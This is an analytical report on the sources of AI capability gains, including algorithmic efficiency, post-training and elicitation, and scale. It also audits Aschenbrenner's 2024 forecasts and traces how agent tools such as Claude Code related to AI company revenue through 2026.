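| Estimate | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
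| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges for Scher and for Ho's best guess are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three more estimates, all between about 3 and 4 per year. The estimates may agree on such a small number partly because researchers have limited data, since few developers disclose how much compute they spend on post-training.

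Estimates based on a few models can be very inaccurate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with perhaps a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, it would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year. More likely, the two companies' methods already differed in quality. Whitfill argues that ignoring such differences may have made the 2024 estimate up to nine times too high.

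There is also reason to doubt that efficiency grows as fast as tenfold per year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came almost six years after GPT-2, would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Epoch AI sees no changes in model design large enough to explain this, and is not sure that better data and compute-dependent gains explain the rest. The evidence for growth of several times per year is stronger than the evidence for tenfold growth.

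The 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold per year is too wide to show whether efficiency or training compute contributes more. Over three years, the low end gives an 8-fold gain and the high end a 125,000-fold gain. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold per year since 2020. At that rate, efficiency would account for 30% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, at the low end, 59% at Ho's central estimate and 71% at the high end.

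Even that division assumes that efficiency and compute contribute separately. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a counterexample in which a series of Transformers all use the same efficient design, but each is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% per year when measured against an LSTM, but they have a constant twofold advantage over a standard Transformer. Whether the series shows progress therefore depends only on the model chosen for comparison, since the design never changes.

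Multiplying separately measured gains can also overstate their combined effect. In the MIT experiments, the improvements together were worth 7.9 times the compute, while multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. In Patel and Han's figures, newer data and newer recipes together were worth 1.57 times the compute per year, or about 15-fold over six years, while the product of their separate gains is 44. Voting and lookup may be an exception, since Fang and colleagues found that their gains multiplied almost perfectly.

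### Reasoning training becomes a large expense

When OpenAI introduced reasoning models, post-training was such a small part of the budget that developers could multiply it at little cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most models before then used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In its illustrative example, a developer could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training methods, or get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new methods.

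GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, and still did better on many tasks, including coding and search. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all of its gains over 18 months came from post-training.

Measurements of the base models now support part of this account. Pre-training loss is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the post in response to loss figures that OpenAI had published. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on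 an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on the index. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. This is the best public evidence that post-training can replace scale, because base model quality is measured separately. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. However, the index favours the kinds of task that reasoning helps with, and the comparison covers only training compute, although reasoning models also use more compute at inference.

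Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training because post-training a model of that size would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were gaining ground. It would also have required high-quality training tasks that OpenAI probably did not yet have. Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

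The low starting point also meant that large gains could not keep coming from small additions to total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that starts at 1% of its pre-training compute would reach 100% in eight months. The next tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord likewise attributes the rapid early gains to the very low base and expects further increases of this size to become impractical soon. Grok 4 may already have reached this point in 2025, since one commenter estimates that its reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training.

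Gains from such a run still count as elicitation gains, since the initial training run is no larger. But the developer needs many more chips, so a chip shortage would limit this kind of elicitation almost as directly as it limits scale. It would not limit gains from prompts and tools in the same way.

### The largest models of 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and this seems to have been right. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, the highest estimate for any model. The previous record in Epoch AI's data was Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI had judged that GPT-4.5 took slightly less compute to train than Grok 4.

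The record has nevertheless risen less than 2-fold in about 14 months, whereas the long-run trend of 5-fold per year would have raised it more than 6-fold. The true record may be higher, because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

Anthropic's models are the main example of progress with less compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ calculations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). In early 2025, Epoch AI expected the next generation of leading models to use around 3 × 10²⁶.

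The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, notes that the statement is compatible with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* had put the largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations. In December, Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. These guesses differ by a factor of about four, so they can't show how much of the models' lead comes from scale.

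Better base models have become important again. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs and more efficient training both lower the loss, so the acceleration alone does not show which was responsible.

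In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues from such figures that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, and the table above shows how large this can be. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 favours Kaplan, because loss fell only from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.902 for o3 while ability rose greatly. The results of 2026 fit Pachocki's view better, but OpenAI was improving its post-training over the same months, so they don't isolate the effect of the base model.

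### Substitutes and complements

Elicitation and scale are substitutes when a developer wants to reach a given level of ability. For example, o1 overtook GPT-4.5 with a weaker base model, and most of the 2026 Claude models needed less compute than forecasters had expected. Elicitation and scale are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. They can be both at once, as they would be if ability equaled scale multiplied by elicitation. A scale of 4 with an elicitation of 1 would give the same ability as a scale of 2 with an elicitation of 2, so one could replace the other. But one more unit of elicitation would add 4 to the larger model's ability and only 2 to the smaller one's.

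To test whether a technique and scale are complements, researchers need scores from a smaller and a larger base model, each with and without the technique. All four scores are available for chain-of-thought prompting. Worked steps raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on word problems by 20 points and the 540-billion-parameter model's by 39 points, so in this case the technique and scale were complements.

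One of the four results is missing for OpenAI's reasoning training, because OpenAI did not release a version of GPT-4.5 with o1's training. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, so that version would have scored 152.5 if the gains from reasoning training and from a better base model simply added up. A higher score would have shown that reasoning training helps a better base model more, and a lower score that the two gains partly overlap. Reasoning training needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, so a better base model probably increases its benefit up to some level of ability, but this does not show that the benefit keeps growing beyond that level.

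If initial training runs stopped growing tomorrow, elicitation would probably still bring substantial gains for a while. OpenAI's models improved for about two years on base models that hardly changed, and Yue and colleagues found that base models given 256 attempts scored more than 40 points higher than their trained versions did in one. But reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of the training budget at the start of those two years, and developers can't repeat the increase since then from today's level.

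## How have forecasts used these gains, and how well have they done?

Forecasters had to guess how gains from scale, efficiency and elicitation would add up before most of this evidence existed. In the best-known attempt, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner argued that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He based this largely on adding up the gains he expected from each source, and others have since checked his calculation against data on training and revenue.

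### Adding up orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency. Gains in the two therefore add when measured in orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in compute is 1 order of magnitude and a threefold gain in efficiency is about 0.5, so together they raise effective compute by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30-fold.

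He estimated that training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that better methods added another 1 to 2. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he expected a similar increase by the end of 2027 to bring a similar jump in ability.

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude per year | Four years at that rate | His range for the end of 2027 |
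|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 3 to 6 |

Four years at these rates give a 10,000-fold increase, but Aschenbrenner's best guess was about 5 orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. With that much more effective compute, a model as good as GPT-4 that once took three months to train would take about a minute. Most of the gap between the two figures may come from the longer period, since the end of 2027 is 4.8 years after GPT-4's release. If it doesn't, training compute would have to grow by about 3 orders of magnitude, which implies a cluster of chips costing more than $100 billion. Aschenbrenner considered a cluster of that size plausible but less likely than a smaller one.

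### Where unhobbling fits

Later summaries differ on whether unhobbling is part of this sum. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentary on the essay, describes two rates of half an order of magnitude per year, with unhobbling on top. Nathan Delisle's *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (2025) gives unhobbling the same rate of its own and quotes Aschenbrenner saying so.

The essay supports the first reading. Aschenbrenner gives yearly rates for compute and algorithms but none for unhobbling, and he notes that his main chart leaves it out. The sentence Delisle quotes does not appear in the chapter with the sum. Delisle's own total also supports the first reading, because he says the three sources add up to roughly one order of magnitude per year, while three sources at half an order of magnitude each would add up to 1.5. Over four years, the extra half order of magnitude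 per year would multiply the forecast by 100.

Aschenbrenner sets out to count all three sources in units of effective compute, but calls unhobbling the hardest to quantify. He also judges that its gains were roughly as large as those from the other two. As part of his evidence, he cites METR's tests of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released on 20%, and a later version with better post-training, tools and scaffolding on nearly 40%. He also cites Devin's score on SWE-bench as a gain from its scaffold, although nobody had run Devin's model in a simpler scaffold.

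One of his examples shows why a steady yearly rate would have fit poorly. In experiments with the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace 1 order of magnitude of training compute. He reasoned that if language models behaved similarly, letting them use 10,000 times as many tokens might be worth 3 orders of magnitude of training compute. That single change would add more than four years of growth in training compute at his usual rate.

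He was right that models would learn to use far more tokens, and OpenAI released o1 three months later. But he overestimated how much work the tokens would represent. He assumed a person thinks at about 100 tokens per minute, so 50 million tokens would equal about four years of full-time work. But with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI found an 80% time horizon of 14 hours for the most capable models on its narrow cyber tasks. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because many tasks use fewer tokens than the limit.

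Aschenbrenner's forecasts of test scores did better. In 2024, the best score on GPQA Diamond was about 60%, and he expected models to saturate the test within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists a score of 94.3% by May 2026. This does little to confirm his sum, however, because much of the early improvement came from reasoning training, a form of unhobbling that the sum leaves out, while OpenAI kept using the GPT-4o base model.

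### The 2025 audit

Delisle compared the essay with public data from its first year and concluded that the predicted pace was roughly supported. For training compute, he started from an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-4 and extended it at half an order of magnitude per year:

C(t) = 2.1 × 10²⁵ · 10^(0.5t)

Here t is the number of years since GPT-4's release. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training, was 0.76 orders of magnitude below this line, and xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 above it. Delisle suggested that counting overheads could bring Behemoth close to the line, but the figure for GPT-4 would probably need the same correction.

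Newer estimates support him on the largest runs. The line reaches about 1.2 × 10²⁷ calculations by September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 9.4 × 10²⁶, only 0.1 orders of magnitude less. The line is a poor guide to leading models in general, though, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that amount.

His case for algorithmic efficiency is weaker. He multiplied the savings from better optimisers (the rules for adjusting a model's weights), from designs that use only part of the model for each token, and from better data. The product was between 3.5-fold and 10-fold, which he spread over 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude per year. But the audit came 27 months after GPT-4's release, and some of his evidence on data dates from late 2024 and 2025. Over 27 months, the same gains come to about 0.25 to 0.45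 orders of magnitude per year, just under Aschenbrenner's rate. Most published estimates are close to half an order of magnitude per year, although Epoch AI's Anson Ho favours a full order of magnitude with post-training included.

### Why the unhobbling estimate is weak

To estimate the gains from unhobbling, Delisle collected results published between June 2024 and May 2025. He judged that new training methods typically brought gains of 2 to 5 times on a task, and that tools and other additions at the time of use brought gains of 1 to 3 times. He put the combined effect at about 3.6-fold per year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9. He called this way of combining gains unrigorous.

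The calculation is also hard to reproduce. The midpoints of his two ranges are 3.5 and 2, and their product is 7, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. His lower figure of 0.56 seems to include a discount for overlaps and failures that he doesn't specify.

A larger problem is that most of the results do not measure compute at all.

| Result in the audit | What it measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero rises from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024 | Accuracy | The later answers are much longer |
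| Self-refinement tuning raises a win rate from 9.6% to 25.8% | Preference for the model's answers | A better-liked answer may need no more ability |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent scores 87% and 58% on two web tests | Accuracy | There is no earlier score to compare |
| LongSpec shortens the wait for answers about long texts | Speed | The model's ability does not change |

Delisle describes the DeepSeek result as a 4.5-fold jump, which is the ratio of the two scores (71.0 to 15.6), not a compute-equivalent gain. On the invented S-curve used earlier, which has a slope of 2, the same rise would be equivalent to about 20 times the training compute. With a slope of 0.8, like the one Fang and colleagues measured on MMLU, it would be equivalent to about 1,700 times. A ratio of scores also depends on the starting score, since a model that scores 50% can at most double it.

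Delisle's DeepSeek entry also contains an error. Its two scores match the original version of the paper, but it gives the base model 56 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. The mistake does not affect the scores, but it would matter to anyone converting them into training compute. Delisle also includes direct preference optimisation, a less compute-intensive way to train on human preferences, though researchers introduced it in May 2023, a year before the period he meant to cover.

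The techniques also come from different models and tests, and several are rival versions of the same idea, so no developer would benefit from all of them. A year's worth of techniques does not establish a yearly rate. Ho and Berg's central estimate, published after the audit, is a tenfold gain, or 1 order of magnitude, from reasoning alone. That is above the top of Delisle's range, but developers can introduce reasoning only once. Half an order of magnitude per year is a reasonable guess for unhobbling, but the audit gives little reason to prefer it to a figure twice or half as large.

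*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates growth in effective compute as on track. It relies on Delisle's audit for that rating and adds no new data, so it does not independently confirm the audit. It grades only the two growth rates of half an order of magnitude a year, not unhobbling.

### What an order of magnitude buys

To predict what a model can do, a forecaster has to estimate both its effective compute and how much ability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* attempts the second estimate for AI systems that are already about as good as top human experts.

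Its guess is that one order of magnitude could simultaneously triple the number of copies of the system, make each run 1.25 times as fast, and improve the quality of its work by about 1.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how widely people in a profession differ. In a profession of 2 million people, someone 4 standard deviations above the median ranks about 63rd, and someone 5 above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

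At that rate, Aschenbrenner's 5 orders of magnitude would bring 243 times as many copies, about 3 times the speed and a quality gain of 6 standard deviations. That would fit his expectation that models would outperform the best experts. But his count starts from GPT-4, well below the level Redwood Research has in mind, and the conversion is very uncertain.

The figure of 1.2 comes mainly from exams. GPT-4 did about 1 standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. The gain was 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but only 0.5 on the SAT, the college admission test. Other comparisons suggest higher rates: 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude from human brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 from the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Over 5 orders of magnitude, a rate of 1 would produce a system comparable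 to the best person in a large profession, while a rate of 6 would produce one with no human equivalent.

Redwood Research also points to o1-preview, o1 and o3, each about 1 standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and mathematics. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. However, if most of the extra compute went to reinforcement learning, the increase is not comparable to making a whole training run ten times larger.

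Exam results also may not predict how well a model does paid work. A model that matches a professional overall may be far better at some parts of the job and worse at others. In some fields, being much better than the best human may add little. A compute multiplier also doesn't describe the change that Aschenbrenner cared about most, from a chatbot to an agent.

### Forecasts in which progress speeds up

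Aschenbrenner treated progress to 2027 as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Redwood Research estimates overall progress at about 15-fold (1.2 orders of magnitude) per year, with no separate term for unhobbling. Over four years, that comes to 4.7 orders of magnitude, close to Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5, but his figure covers only base models. Two forecasters can therefore report nearly the same total and still disagree about how much progress will come from elicitation.

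In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, progress speeds up as AI systems take over AI research. As Redwood Research describes the scenario, research has already sped up substantially by the time AI systems become superhuman programmers, and it speeds up further before they can do all of the work. Under that assumption, better coding agents are more useful products and also speed up progress on the next model.

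Aschenbrenner also expected acceleration, but only after AI could do the research itself. He thought a decade of algorithmic progress, or at least 5 orders of magnitude, might then fit into a year. Redwood Research's median estimate for the first year after full automation is 6 orders of magnitude, or about five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

Forecasts of this kind can easily count the same acceleration twice. Suppose AI systems improve from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers in one year, and that AI has already made research three times as fast. That improvement is then equivalent to three years of progress at the ordinary rate, without AI's help. If full automation brings five years of ordinary progress in the next year, the systems should improve by 5/3, or about 1.7 times, as much as they did in the first. A forecaster who ignores the existing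 speed-up would predict five times as much.

### The $100 billion forecast

Aschenbrenner also forecast that a single big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would reach a revenue run rate of $100 billion from AI products and services around mid-2026, a date suggested by a simple extrapolation. To show that the figure was within reach, he noted that Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, it would bring in about $140 billion a year in revenue.

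His trend came from OpenAI, whose run rate had doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If revenue R doubles every six months, then m months after February 2024

R = $2 billion × 2^(m/6)

This gives only about $51 billion by June 2026 and reaches $100 billion after about 34 months, in December 2026. Aschenbrenner's earlier date depends on rounding. He supposed that a company would reach $10 billion in early 2025, but even if its revenue doubled every six months from January 2025, it would not reach $100 billion until September 2026.

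The first part of the forecast held up. According to Delisle, Microsoft's AI business had a run rate of $13 billion in January 2025, and OpenAI reached $10 billion that June. Microsoft then fell behind the forecast. Its AI run rate passed $37 billion in the results it announced in April 2026, doubling about every ten months (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Posts $37B AI Run Rate, Up 123%*). Gerut (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone* that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, passed $100 billion in annual revenue, but this does not meet the forecast because Azure also sells ordinary computing and storage.

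The AI developers grew faster. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion at the end of July, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports $81 billion at the end of October, based on a securities filing. For OpenAI, 凤凰网's *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026) cites a CNBC report of $40 billion in August, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports about $50 billion through November. The table compares these run rates with the formula, in billions of dollars.

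| Month in 2026 | Formula | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|
| April | 40 | Microsoft's AI business, 37 |
| May | 45 | Anthropic, 47 |
| July | 57 | Anthropic, 65 |
| August | 64 | OpenAI, 40 |
| October | 81 | Anthropic, 81 |
| November | 91 | OpenAI, 50 |

The forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026 was wrong for all of these companies, but the doubling rule behind it came very close for Anthropic. Some of that is luck, because picking the fastest-growing company afterwards usually gives a better match. Aschenbrenner took the trend from OpenAI, which now earns little more than half of what the rule predicts. If he had meant the industry, he would have been nearly on time, because Anthropic and OpenAI together passed $100 billion around the end of July.

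Earlier reviews were harsher. *How did Leo do?* (2026), a March evaluation that relied on Claude for its analysis, called revenue his clearest miss and put the best figure at $60 billion. The two-year scorecard, from June, also judged revenue to be well behind, but it used spring figures of about $20 billion for Anthropic, whose revenue had more than doubled from that level by May. A commenter on the March evaluation pointed out that an error of less than a factor of two is not large for such a forecast. When revenue doubles every six months, an error of that size means the revenue arrives less than six months late.

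Aschenbrenner also warned that unhobbling could make revenue jump suddenly instead of growing smoothly. He expected companies to need a lot of work to fit chatbots and other partly capable systems into their routines, but to find it much easier to adopt an agent that could join like a new employee. Anthropic's ninefold growth in the first ten months of 2026 looks like such a jump, but the run rates alone do not show whether better agents caused it.

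## Did these gains bring more users and revenue?

AI companies usually change several things at once. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic released new models, launched new products and changed what its business customers pay. If revenue rises after an elicitation gain, something else may therefore have caused the increase.

### How to separate the causes

The best evidence would come from a company that puts an unchanged model into a new interface or scaffold. If use then jumps, a larger model can't be the cause. When a company puts a new model into an existing product, a jump in use suggests that the model caused it. But this doesn't show that scale was responsible, since more efficient training or post-training may have improved the model. Both comparisons are easier when months pass between the release of the new product and the new model.

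AI use was growing anyway, so a comparison product is also needed. Suppose use of a product quadruples after it gets a new scaffold, while use of a similar product on the same model doubles. The estimated effect is

effect = growth of the changed product / growth of the unchanged product = 4 / 2 = 2

This comparison works only if the two products would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It also exaggerates the effect if customers switched from one product to the other, because each switch raises one product's number and lowers the other's.

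### ChatGPT in 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. By February 2023 it was the fastest-growing consumer app in history, as the programmer Simon Willison recalls in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026).

OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. The tuning followed the InstructGPT method. The main addition was a set of sample conversations in which trainers wrote both sides, so the model learned to handle follow-up questions. OpenAI also offered the model for free in a simple chat window.

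Two days before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another instruction-tuned model from the GPT-3.5 series, through its developer interface. Users had to write software or type into a test page meant for developers, and pay by the token once their trial credit ran out. The general public took little notice. Both products drew on the same generation of base models, so the base model can't explain why only ChatGPT reached a mass audience.

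The comparison doesn't show which of the other changes mattered most, because OpenAI introduced the conversational tuning, the chat window and the free access on the same day. Free access clearly mattered a lot, since only 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, or about 5.6%, were paying consumer subscribers in February 2026, according to Willison. Even at $20 a month each, those subscribers would bring in about $12 billion a year, less than Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $14 billion that month.

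ChatGPT is therefore strong evidence that tuning and packaging can bring users to an existing model, but much weaker evidence about revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still only about $1 billion in August 2023, nine months after the launch.

### GPT-4.5 and Claude Code

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Code as a preview, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had a much better base model than GPT-4o but no reasoning training.

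Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4.5 a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. He said talking to it felt like talking to a thoughtful person, and some early users liked its writing. But OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 90 cents on GPT-4.5 and 3.5 cents on GPT-4o.

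Less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from its developer interface in July. At the same time, it released GPT-4.1, which it said performed as well or better on many important tasks at much lower cost. Few developers could have built a business on GPT-4.5 in that time, though it stayed available in ChatGPT for a while longer.

GPT-4.5 is the clearest commercial failure of a scale-up in these years. But its failure shows only that a larger model without reasoning training did not sell well at 15 to 30 times the price of the existing one. OpenAI never sold a GPT-4.5 with o1's training at a moderate price, so demand for such a model is unknown.

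### Anthropic's revenue

Claude Code grew slowly at first compared with later. The best record of its effect is in Anthropic's accounts, which the company published in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before it could sell shares to the public, and in an amendment a week later. The table combines figures from two reports on these documents, Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), with nine-month totals from the research firm Sacra. The revenue for the first and last quarters of 2025 comes from subtracting the other quarters from the totals.

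| Quarter | Revenue, in millions of dollars | Growth over previous quarter | Some of the releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code preview (February) |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% | Claude 4 models and general release of Claude Code (May) |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (end of September) |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 (November) |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% | Claude Cowork preview (January), Claude Opus 4.6 (February) |
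| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% | Claude Opus 4.7 (April), Claude Fable 5 (June) |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% | Claude Opus 5 |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Revenue growth slowed during 2025, even though Claude Code was on sale for most of the year. Growth sped up sharply after November 2025 and slowed again in the summer of 2026.

### What changed in November 2025

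Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, nine months after Claude Code. Willison (2026) writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that he had not used Claude Code every day until then, because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, the first result was usually right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, made its coding agent Codex similarly dependable. Many developers then experimented with the tools over the December holidays and began using them for real work in January.

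In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison calls the new models incremental improvements that happened to cross a threshold. An improvement that adds 15 points to a benchmark can turn a tool that wastes time into one worth paying for. Suppose an agent's work saves a developer an hour when it is right, but takes an hour and a half to check and repair when it is wrong. With a 55% success rate, the developer loses an average of about 8 minutes per task. With a 70% rate, the developer saves an average of 15 minutes.

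Willison is one developer, and an enthusiastic one, but Anthropic's figures show growth at the same time. On 12 February 2026, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), the company reported a run rate of over $2.5 billion for Claude Code, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Weekly users had also doubled in those six weeks, so most of the early growth seems to have come from new users, with little change in spending per user.

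Over the same six weeks, Anthropic's total run rate grew from about $9 billion to $14 billion. If Claude Code's run rate went from exactly $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, the rest of the company's grew from $7.75 billion to $11.5 billion, a factor of 1.48. By the formula above, Claude Code's growth factor was about 1.35 times that of Anthropic's other products, which ran on the same models. Claude Code also contributed about a quarter of the total increase.

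The rest of Anthropic's revenue is an imperfect comparison, because much of it also came from coding agents. Willison cites a report from August 2025 that two customers, the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue when the total was about $4 billion. The factor of 1.35 understates how much agents raised sales if other companies' agents also benefited from Opus 4.5, and it overstates the effect of Claude Code if developers were moving to it from Cursor.

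The total kept growing quickly. It was $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to announcements collected by Willison (2026). It reached $65 billion by the end of July and $81 billion by the end of October. It grew about 36% a month until mid-February, 54% a month from then until early April, and roughly 40% a month until mid-May. Growth then slowed to about 13% a month and, from August, to 7%.

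Run rates can exaggerate short bursts of use. According to a Reuters column that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. But the quarterly accounts show the same overall pattern. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which is between the run rates for July and October.

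### Better models or better software?

The software was already on sale when growth sped up, which suggests the models caused the faster growth. The scaffold experiments are consistent with this, since a year of updates to Claude Code brought no large gain on hard tasks, although the updates may have made the product more pleasant to use.

The improvement in the models could still be an elicitation gain. Random Chaos' *Six months of LLM progress*, a summary of a talk by Willison, traces the November jump to a year of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, combined with the Codex and Claude Code scaffolds. SemiAnalysis independently reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 series still used the GPT-4o base model, which supports this explanation. If that includes GPT-5.1, Codex became dependable without a larger initial training run. There is no comparable information about Opus 4.5, which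 may have had a new base model.

Claude Cowork is closer to a test of new software on an existing model. It is an agent for office work that can read files, operate applications and carry out several steps without showing the user any code. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and without a new model. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point."

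That suggests a new interface can bring in people whom a coding tool had left out. But Claude Code started with a weaker model and far fewer existing customers to draw on, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $376 million when Claude Code came out and more than five times that just before Cowork. Rijo also reports that most office users who don't write code spend very little. Cowork therefore resembles ChatGPT on a smaller scale, with good evidence of new users but little so far of new revenue.

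### What drove growth, according to the filing

Anthropic attributes its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 mainly to higher usage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. With the same usage but without these reductions and discounts, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

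According to Sacra, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, and the customer pays for each call, whereas a flat chatbot subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber uses it. An elicitation gain that turns a chatbot into an agent can therefore raise revenue even if the number of users stays the same.

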